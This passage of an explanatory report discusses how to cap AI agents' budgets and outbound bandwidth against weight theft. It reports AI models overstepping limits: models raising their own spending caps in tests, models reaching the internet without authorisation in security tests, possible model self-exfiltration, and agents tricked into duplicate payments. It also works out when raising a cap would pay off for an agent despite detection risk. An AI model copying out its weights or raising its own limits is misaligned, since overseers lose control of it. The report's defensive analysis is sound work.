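| Passwords and keys, 1 megabyte | Under 1 millisecond | 0.08 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

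At the highest speed, the weights would probably be gone before anyone had read the first alert, while at the lowest the security team would have more than a week to respond. The same limit does almost nothing for the passwords, which leave in under a second, so a company has to protect small secrets in other ways, such as by restricting who can read them. Small files can also be valuable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states, lists assets to protect, including research and software that could help a rival build a similar model.

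A bandwidth limit slows every sender equally, whether it is an outsider with a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a model trying to copy itself out of the data centre. Anthropic wants theft of its model weights to be very difficult even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Its February 2026 risk report also assesses the danger of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat and expect most defences against state attackers to help against it too.

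### Holding back each packet

*SNAS* (2026) describes a system that runs untrusted programs in sandboxes and limits their bandwidth in software. A small program inside the operating system's kernel handles each outgoing packet. It looks up the permitted rate, uses the packet's size to calculate the earliest time the packet may leave, and writes that time on the packet. The kernel holds the packet until then. At 10 megabits a second, a 1,500-byte packet uses 1.2 milliseconds of the allowance, so the next one has to wait that long. If a sandboxed program sends too much, its traffic slows down, much as a process runs more slowly under `cpu.max`.

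This kind of limiter runs on the machine it limits. It can limit a sandboxed program, but an attacker who takes over the kernel can change the rate. The limits in *SNAS* are also set separately for each machine, so the total allowed rate grows with the number of machines. An attacker who controlled 1,000 machines, each limited to 10 megabits a second, could send a different part of the weights from each and copy a terabyte in 13 minutes.

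Both problems are reasons to put the limit at the boundary around all the machines, in equipment that none of them can configure. Thiergart and colleagues propose this for *Weight Enclaves*, their name for isolated areas that contain every system with direct access to the weights. They want a physical limit on each enclave's outbound bandwidth, to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail.

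### How much time the defenders need

A limit that only delays a theft is useful if someone stops the transfer before it finishes. If the defenders take *D* seconds to notice a theft and *C* seconds to cut the connection, the rate *R* for weights of *S* bytes has to satisfy

*R* < 8*S* / (*D* + *C*).

Suppose a security team needs two days to notice unusual traffic and another day to confirm the theft and stop it. To prevent a full copy of one terabyte of weights from leaving in those three days, the limit must be below about 31 megabits a second. If a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the limit would have to be below about 8 megabits a second. The operator should therefore base the calculation on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

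Anthropic plans to have security systems block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Automatic blocking makes *C* very short, but *D* can still be long. A thief sending one megabit per second takes 93 days to send a terabyte, and that traffic may not look unusual on a busy connection.

One incident gives a rough idea of how much longer it can take to notice a breach than to contain it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key to several Anthropic models. One of these, Mythos Preview, remained reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get any weights, but at 10 megabits a second, 1.5 terabytes could leave a data centre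 in two weeks, and less than 7 gigabytes in 90 minutes. A bulk transfer may be easier to spot than misuse of a key, so detection might be faster in a real theft of weights. Even so, most of the delay that a rate limit creates has to cover the time before anyone notices.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining limits on all outbound channels with monitoring and an established incident response procedure that includes quick ways to revoke access. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal for January 2027 of keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models.

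A low enough limit can work even if nobody responds to the theft. At 100 kilobits a second, a terabyte takes two and a half years to copy, by which time the model would probably be out of date. The operator could also cap the total amount of data that leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use. A cap of 10 gigabytes a month would still allow over three million 3-kilobyte answers, and a thief who used all of it would need more than eight years to copy a terabyte.

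### The traffic that has to leave

A limit on outgoing data protects a model's weights less as the data centre serves more customers, because the limit must be high enough to let their answers out. Suppose each answer streams at 50 tokens a second and each token takes 4 bytes. Ten thousand simultaneous answers then need 16 megabits a second, before network protocol overhead. A million need 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief who could use that whole allowance would copy a terabyte of weights in 83 minutes.

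A thief who used the whole allowance would also crowd out the customers, whose complaints might expose the theft, so a careful thief would take only the spare capacity. With a limit of 20 megabits a second and 16 in use, the thief has 4, and sending out a terabyte takes 23 days. An operator gains time by keeping the limit close to actual traffic, but then a sudden rise in demand slows everyone's answers. If the limit rose automatically with traffic, as Uber's limits do, a patient thief's own transfers would help to raise it.

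*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that compressing answers allows a stricter limit on outbound traffic, because text compresses very well while weights generally do not. If the answers shrank to a quarter of their size, the million customers would need 400 megabits a second instead of 1,600, and sending out a terabyte at that rate would take about five and a half hours. The paper also suggests having a less capable model outside the strictest boundary write the full answers. This model asks the most capable model questions, and the replies may contain only a small number of bits. This would cut the strong model's outbound traffic much further, but customers would get text written by the weaker model.

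A company's internal work can require much more bandwidth than serving its customers. Computers that train a model together have to exchange *gradients*, the corrections to its weights, and a full set can be about as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires each Weight Enclave to be in a single building, and any transfer too large for the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They mention carrying the gradients between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative and list the problem among their open questions.

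### Exits and exceptions

A limit on one connection does little if data can leave by another. Before Anthropic could restrict its outbound traffic, it had to find out where data was leaving its systems. Anthropic reports that this work also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company could get that benefit by measuring its traffic, before setting any limit.

Exits can also appear by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. No weights were stolen, but a similar mistake around a system that held weights would create an exit with no limit on how fast data could leave.

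Other companies' data centres are harder for a developer to control. Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and that Anthropic is therefore probably not protected against corporate spies at those companies. Anthropic's 2025 report requires its partners to have equivalent controls, such as access approval and protection against insiders. Even so, a bandwidth limit at the developer's own boundary does not slow data that leaves through the host's network. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic expects attackers to have more places to target as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

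Staff also need exceptions, for example to move a model to a new data centre or make a backup. A single exception at 10 gigabits a second lets a terabyte out in 13 minutes, however strict the limit is elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as unfinished work. Exceptions can last longer than anyone intends. The commentary says that traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback contractors ran for nearly a year without the filters that block dangerous biological content. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. An exception to a bandwidth limit, like Citigroup's temporary increase, therefore needs an expiry date, and the meter should keep counting while the exception is in force.

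### From a low limit to no connection

In 2025 Anthropic called its bandwidth controls "preliminary" and expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft "very difficult". In February 2026 it listed them first among ten notable controls and said they make large thefts slower and easier to detect. This claim is more modest than the 2025 goal and does not show that Anthropic has reached it. According to the commentary, the August report lists the controls again, but the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the bandwidth limit has a known weakness.

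Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to protect its model weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic does not claim that they protect against states that target the company specifically or insiders who have that access. A bandwidth limit would slow these attackers too, but they are the most likely to find a route the limit doesn't cover or get someone to grant an exception.

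Thiergart and colleagues design for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They put the Weight Enclaves inside a larger network that is *air-gapped*, or not connected to any outside network. They thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note in the draft that this does not imply endorsement.

Anthropic regards its bandwidth limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, but its estimate of when it could use such networks has changed. In February 2026 it proposed a small-scale version of a secure research environment, with isolated networks and "green lines" for limited remote connections, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). In May it moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes,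 mostly to measure how much they would slow its staff down, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. An air gap also needs matching physical security, because someone could carry several terabytes out of the building on a drive, but Anthropic had not focused on this.

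## Arguments for and against letting a system manage its own budget

In most of the cases so far, a limit worked best when the system it applied to could not change it. The drawback is that an agent in the middle of a task often has more information about what the task needs than the person who set the limit, so a limit it cannot change will sometimes stop useful work. There are five main reasons to accept this drawback. Some justify only preventing an agent from keeping its own count, while others justify denying it the authority to raise its limit.

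### More resources help with most goals

Suppose the shop's mail agent has 80 customers to answer and a limit of 50 messages. If it can raise the limit, it has a reason to do so, because a higher limit would let it finish. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have such reasons. He called the resulting tendencies *drives*, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being unplugged, and it would try to steal resources because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost every goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on his website Self-Aware Systems, adds that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors, which could lead it to rob banks.

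The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. He argued that some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that an agent will not necessarily seek resources just because they would help it achieve its ends. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his own ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, hoarding resources would be irrational for a superintelligent agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, because it would delay the delivery. Gallow also works out which choices an agent's desires would tend to favour if they were drawn at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or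 allow more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that agents have several goals at once. Thorstad says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Showing that resources are useful to an agent therefore does not show that the agent will do whatever it takes to get them.

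In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replied to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad with a partial defence. He describes each position an agent could reach by the set of *lotteries* available there, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If position A offers every lottery that position B offers and more, the best lottery in A is at least as good as the best in B, whatever the agent wants. An agent with random goals that breaks ties at random will therefore choose A more than half the time. If A extends the lotteries of B in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose A, even if that means a small loss or risk. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power can have this effect, but he admits the claim requires "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices open some options and close others.

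A budget increase that requires no trade-off comes close to Tarsney's ideal case. With a limit of 80 messages, the agent can do everything it could do with 50, because it can leave the other 30 unused. If 40 per cent of its possible tasks needed more than 50 messages, and it tossed a coin to decide whether to raise the limit for the rest, it would raise the limit 70 per cent of the time.

This also weakens Gallow's objection. Pursuing resources can cost more than they are worth, but changing one number on a settings page costs an agent almost nothing. The threat of a penalty may not restore the balance. Suppose the agent cares only about how many customers it answers, and it will answer none if the manager notices the change and stops the run. If she notices with probability *p*, the agent still does better by raising the limit whenever

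(1 − *p*) × 80 > 50,

which means whenever *p* is below 37.5 per cent.

Thorstad's objection is stronger. An agent that also values its instructions can decline to raise its cap even when a higher one would be useful, as one of the ten models in the tests of Circle's wallet did in all 20 of its runs. But the other nine raised their caps at least once, which is enough to justify an outside limit. Thorstad mainly disputes the much larger claim that AI systems would seek power over humanity, and the operator does not have to settle that to justify the limit.

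Omohundro's reasoning also raises a problem for outside limits. He predicted that a system would treat barriers to modifying itself, including those in the operating system, as "problems to solve". If he is right, a limit outside the model will protect less as models get better at finding ways around it. An operator should then search harder for those ways, but she would gain nothing by letting the agent control the limit.

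### Whoever misleads an agent can use its powers

When an agent follows an instruction planted in an email, it acts with all the powers its operator gave it. If the agent can raise its own limit, the writer of the email can raise it too, through the agent. If the limit is enforced outside the agent, the writer can use up only what remains of the budget. This argument applies even to an agent that has excellent values and counts its usage accurately, so it does not depend on the dispute about what goals AI systems will have.

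An agent that stays within its budget may still do harm, because a budget limits how much it does, not what it does. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested this with real payments, giving 12 models a wallet and 80 tasks that required buying data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The models passed 93.8 per cent of the tasks in which the main difficulty was staying within a budget, but only 65.7 per cent of those built around dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks but only 7 of the 26 dishonest-seller tasks.

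Sellers sometimes asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, two models had each spent 1.2 cents when a seller asked them to pay again.

| Model | What it did next | Total spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused, and paid another seller 1 cent | 2.2 cents | Passed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Paid the same seller another 0.1 cents | 1.3 cents | Failed |

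The agent that was tricked spent less, so a tighter cap of 1.5 cents would have blocked the legitimate purchase and allowed the duplicate payment.

The three researchers work for BlockRun, a payments firm that also operates the gateway they ran the models through, so the firm has a commercial interest in the subject. They scored one run per model and task, and the budgets in their published examples are only a few cents. The pass marks are still fairly trustworthy, because software checked each payment against the seller's quote and the delivery.

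Some people conclude from cases like these that budgets are irrelevant, because a single permitted action can do great harm. They are right about some actions. If each action can cause a loss of at most *h*, a cap of *n* actions limits the total loss to *n* × *h*, which is reassuring only when *h* is small. The shop can keep *h* small for refunds by capping the size of each one. It can't do this for deleting the customer database, where the first action does all the damage, so the budget for that action should be zero unless a person approves the exact deletion. Purchases need a check on content as well as amount, and Chen, Hsieh and Fu recommend comparing each one with earlier receipts and list prices before paying. They also recommend giving each model only as much spending authority as its test results justify.

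### One error can cause the overrun and hide it

An agent that counts its own actions uses the same reasoning to do the work and to record it. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop in one run out of 100 and loses count in one run out of 100. If the faults were unrelated, both would happen in one run out of 10,000. If the confusion that causes the loop also spoils the count, both could happen in one run out of 100. A separate counter on the mail server can fail too, but the agent's confusion is unlikely to be the cause.

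Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, recount a failure from late 2025 in which two agents in a four-agent research system kept asking each other for clarification. The exchange lasted eleven days and cost $47,000. The system had no budget, so the case did not test whether agents can manage one. But nothing in the agents' reasoning made them stop, and an agent in that state would be a poor judge of whether it had spent too much.

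Agents can keep accurate accounts on short tasks. Each payment task in the Agent Money Benchmark required an expense report, and a wrong report was the main cause of failure in only 10 of 960 runs. In the cases described earlier, agents misjudged their deadlines or token balance after software had shortened or replaced their stored conversation. Such errors become more likely as tasks get longer, which is also when budgets matter most.

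This reason supports an outside meter that the agent can read. An agent with such a meter might judge correctly when to stop, so this reason alone doesn't settle who should have the authority to raise the budget.

### A counter is easier to check than a model

The shop's counter is small enough to meet Anderson's requirement that people can test a monitor completely, but a model is not. To find out whether a model will keep to 50 messages by itself, an engineer has to run it many times. If it breaks the limit once in 1,000 runs, she needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this even once. She has to repeat the test for every new version, and her results may not hold in situations she did not try.

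Inspecting the model's goals directly is not yet a practical alternative. Thorstad, who doubts the wider argument about power-seeking, accepts that current systems are hard to interpret and that some faulty goals may go undetected.

An audit of the counter confirms only that the server enforces the number. The number may still be badly chosen, or the counter may measure the wrong thing. The Agent Money Benchmark also includes 76 research questions for which the budget covered data purchases but not the agent's own token use. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of about 0.7 cents per question on data and $2.20 on tokens. An auditor could have found that the data budget was perfectly enforced while the agent spent over 300 times as much outside it.

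### Limits that somebody always extends

Economists call a budget limit a *soft budget constraint* if it is raised whenever someone reaches it. János Kornai developed the idea to explain state-owned firms in socialist economies. In an appreciation excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), Gérard Roland explains that loss-making firms never shut down, kept demanding more and barely responded to prices, which caused general shortage. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) extends the concept to market economies and compares it with other commitment problems, in which a person has good reason to announce a rule and later good reason to break it.

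An agent may use up its $10 limit on a job worth $15 and ask its operator for $6 more. The $10 is gone whatever she decides, so she compares $6 with $15 and agrees. The job will now cost $16, a price she would have refused at the start. If the agent asks for another $6, she agrees again for the same reason. Each decision is reasonable when she makes it, but the total cost of the job has no upper bound, even though the agent can't exceed its limit without her approval.

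The comparison with factories holds only in part. Roland writes that the shortages deeply influenced how managers behaved, but Ye and Tan point out that most agents are discarded after one task, so they cannot learn from a penalty. The people who configure the agents do learn, and if every request for more money succeeds, they have little reason to fix a wasteful prompt or try a cheaper model.

The same reasoning explains why human approval can be a weak safeguard. A busy manager may approve every request, and each approval may even be defensible. The operator can therefore limit the manager too. Suppose the shop's support manager may add no more than 30 messages a day, and only the owner can approve more. If the agent asks for ten messages at a time and the manager always agrees, the agent's limit rises from 50 to 80, and the server refuses the fourth request without consulting her. The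 request page can also show the job's full cost beside its value, so that the manager sees a $16 cost for a job worth $15, not just a request for $6.

If the manager still never refuses anything, her approval adds little except a record of who agreed. The owner would then do better to set a higher limit openly and stop offering extensions.

### The case for self-management

Still, a person who sets a limit in advance has to guess. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks. Ninety will cost $1 each and ten will cost $6 each, but nobody can tell beforehand which is which. A cap of $2 per task stops all ten expensive tasks after spending $20 on them. A cap of $6 per task lets everything finish, but it allows total spending of $600 for work that needs only $150. An agent that could move money to the difficult tasks as it discovered them could finish all 100 on a total budget of $150.

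An agent that sees its budget can also choose a cheaper method, leave out an optional check or finish its most important work first. If it notices early that the money will not last, it can ask for more before it has to stop. Fixed limits cannot do any of this, and strict ones caused legitimate work to be lost in several of the tests described earlier, including some runs behind the gateway that reserves tokens.

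Research on budget-aware models supports part of the argument. According to Ye and Tan, Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that more tool calls alone did not improve agents' results. Agents made good use of a larger allowance when a system called BATS kept them aware of it. Another system, TALE, gives a model a token budget for its reasoning. It cut token use by 68 per cent, with less than a 5 per cent loss of accuracy. SelfBudgeter has the model predict how many tokens a problem will need.

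But the models in the TALE study often exceeded tight budgets. A later system, BudgetThinker, helps models stay within budget by training them and inserting special control tokens as they write. An operator who needs a guarantee still has to enforce the budget from outside the model.

In the example of the 100 tasks, the agent needs authority to divide the $150 among tasks, but not to increase it. The company can enforce that total outside the agent and add a generous ceiling for each task, such as $10, so that a single loop cannot use up the rest. Most of the benefits of self-management come from letting the agent see and divide the budget. The five reasons against it apply mainly to letting the agent keep the official count or raise the total.

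### What Agent Contracts tested

Ye and Tan combine a visible budget with an enforced one. Their *Agent Contract* is a specification with seven parts,

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ),

which are the inputs, the required output, the skills the agent may use, the resource limits, the time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the contract. Under what they call *soft enforcement*, the software tells the agent how much budget remains and leaves it to adapt. Under *hard enforcement*, a monitor outside the agent adds up its use after each action and halts it once it reaches a limit.

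This monitor can let through one call too many, like LiteLLM's cap in Khan's tests. Ye and Tan think a firm guarantee would need changes by the model providers. That seems too pessimistic, since a gateway can already reserve tokens before each call.

In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. The pair attempted each problem twice.

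| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Told of the remaining budget | No | Yes |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 42 | 37 |

The contract cut token use by 90 per cent. Average use under the contract was so far below the 50,000-token limit that the limit can rarely have stopped anything. Most of the saving must have come from either the budget messages or the lower limit on rounds, but Ye and Tan changed both at once, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. They report no statistically significant difference in problems solved, but a test with only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of several percentage points.

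A second experiment split a budget among three agents that researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of their *conservation law*, which requires the agents' shares to add up to no more than the total. Software checks this when it hands out the shares, so the result confirms that the check works but is little evidence of how much the agents then used. In one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

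In another experiment, a model attempted 50 logic puzzles in three modes, with different time limits and settings for how much it should reason. The table's last column excludes runs that timed out, on the assumption that Ye and Tan counted them as failures.

| Mode | Time limit | Solved | Timed out | Solved, among runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% | 95% |
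| Economical | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% | 88% |
| Balanced | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% | 96% |

Ye and Tan interpret the results as a trade-off in which more reasoning produces more correct answers. But the urgent mode was almost as accurate as the balanced one when it finished, so most of the gap came from the time limit. Some of the interrupted puzzles were probably harder than the rest, and the model might have failed them anyway. Even so, the figures illustrate well how a fixed limit can throw away legitimate work.

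The contracts also helped agents finish some work. In a test with 24 emergency announcements, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a limit on its rounds delivered an announcement.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

A hard limit can do damage if it stops an agent partway through a task. Suppose a shop has to warn 30 customers about a faulty kettle, and its agent has 20 messages left. If the agent starts immediately, ten customers will get no warning. An agent in charge of its own limit would add ten messages. This is the most sympathetic case for letting an agent manage its own budget.

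The mail server can deal with this by letting the agent reserve messages for a whole batch. The agent asks for 30, the server refuses before any are sent, and the agent asks the manager for an increase or tells her which customers to call. Databases similarly group related changes into a *transaction* that takes effect either completely or not at all.

Not all work divides into batches so neatly, so the agent also needs a warning in time to finish cleanly. Ye and Tan suggest a single figure for how close an agent is to any of its limits:

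utilisation = the largest of (time elapsed / time allowed) and (amount used / budget) for each resource.

If an agent has used 30 of its 60 minutes and 45 of its 50 messages, its utilisation is 90 per cent, the share of messages used, because messages will run out first. The software could warn the agent when utilisation reaches 80 per cent. Ye and Tan also recommend holding back 10 to 15 per cent of a budget shared between agents for coordination and unexpected costs. An operator could set aside a similar reserve for cleaning up. If the agent could use this reserve for anything, it would just have a larger budget, so the outside software should release it only for listed actions, such as restoring a file or telling a customer that a refund is delayed.

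Agents need a safe way to stop whether or not they have a budget, since networks fail and computers crash. Having money left also doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its task. On one question in the Agent Money Benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent 6 cents on eight purchases and ran out of turns without submitting an answer. GPT-6 Astra spent 2.2 cents on the same question and scored 81 out of 100.

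### An advisory budget inside a hard one

An operator can give the agent an advisory budget to plan with and enforce a higher hard limit outside it. The advisory budget should be based on what the task normally needs, and the hard limit on the largest loss the operator can accept. In Ye and Tan's programming experiment, runs under a contract used about 3,500 tokens on average, so an advisory budget of 7,000 would have been ample for most of them. A hard limit of 50,000 would still have let a run on an unusually difficult problem finish.

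The operator also has to decide whether to tell the agent the hard limit as well as the advisory figure. An agent that knows the hard limit can prepare for the stop, but may treat that limit as its real budget. Revealing both still seems better, because an agent given only the advisory figure may be stopped unexpectedly, which usually does more harm than using some extra tokens. Ye and Tan's experiments do not compare the two policies.

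Recording how often the agent exceeds its advisory budget gives the operator an early warning. If a new version of the shop's model passes its advisory 40 messages twice as often as the old one, the manager can investigate while the server still stops it at 50.

Within the hard limit, the agent can safely lower its own limit, share the budget among sub-agents and decide what to do first, because none of these choices increases the total.

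### Who limits the operator

An operator who controls the hard limit can also raise it for bad reasons. If she bears the consequences herself, that is mostly her own affair, and a business may reasonably decide to spend more on a useful agent. The problem is greater when the consequences fall on other people. Raising the mail agent's limit to 50,000 messages a day would cost the shop very little, but thousands of strangers would receive unwanted mail.

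Someone else then has to limit the operator. The company that relays the shop's mail can cap the shop's whole account, and it has a reason to enforce the cap because other mail services may block it for carrying spam. A second official inside the same organisation may be a much weaker check. In the economies that Kornai studied, the state owned the loss-making firms and also decided whether to keep them open, so requiring further state approval would probably have changed little. Under the Market Access Rule, by contrast, a broker that sets a customer's limit too high risks its own money.
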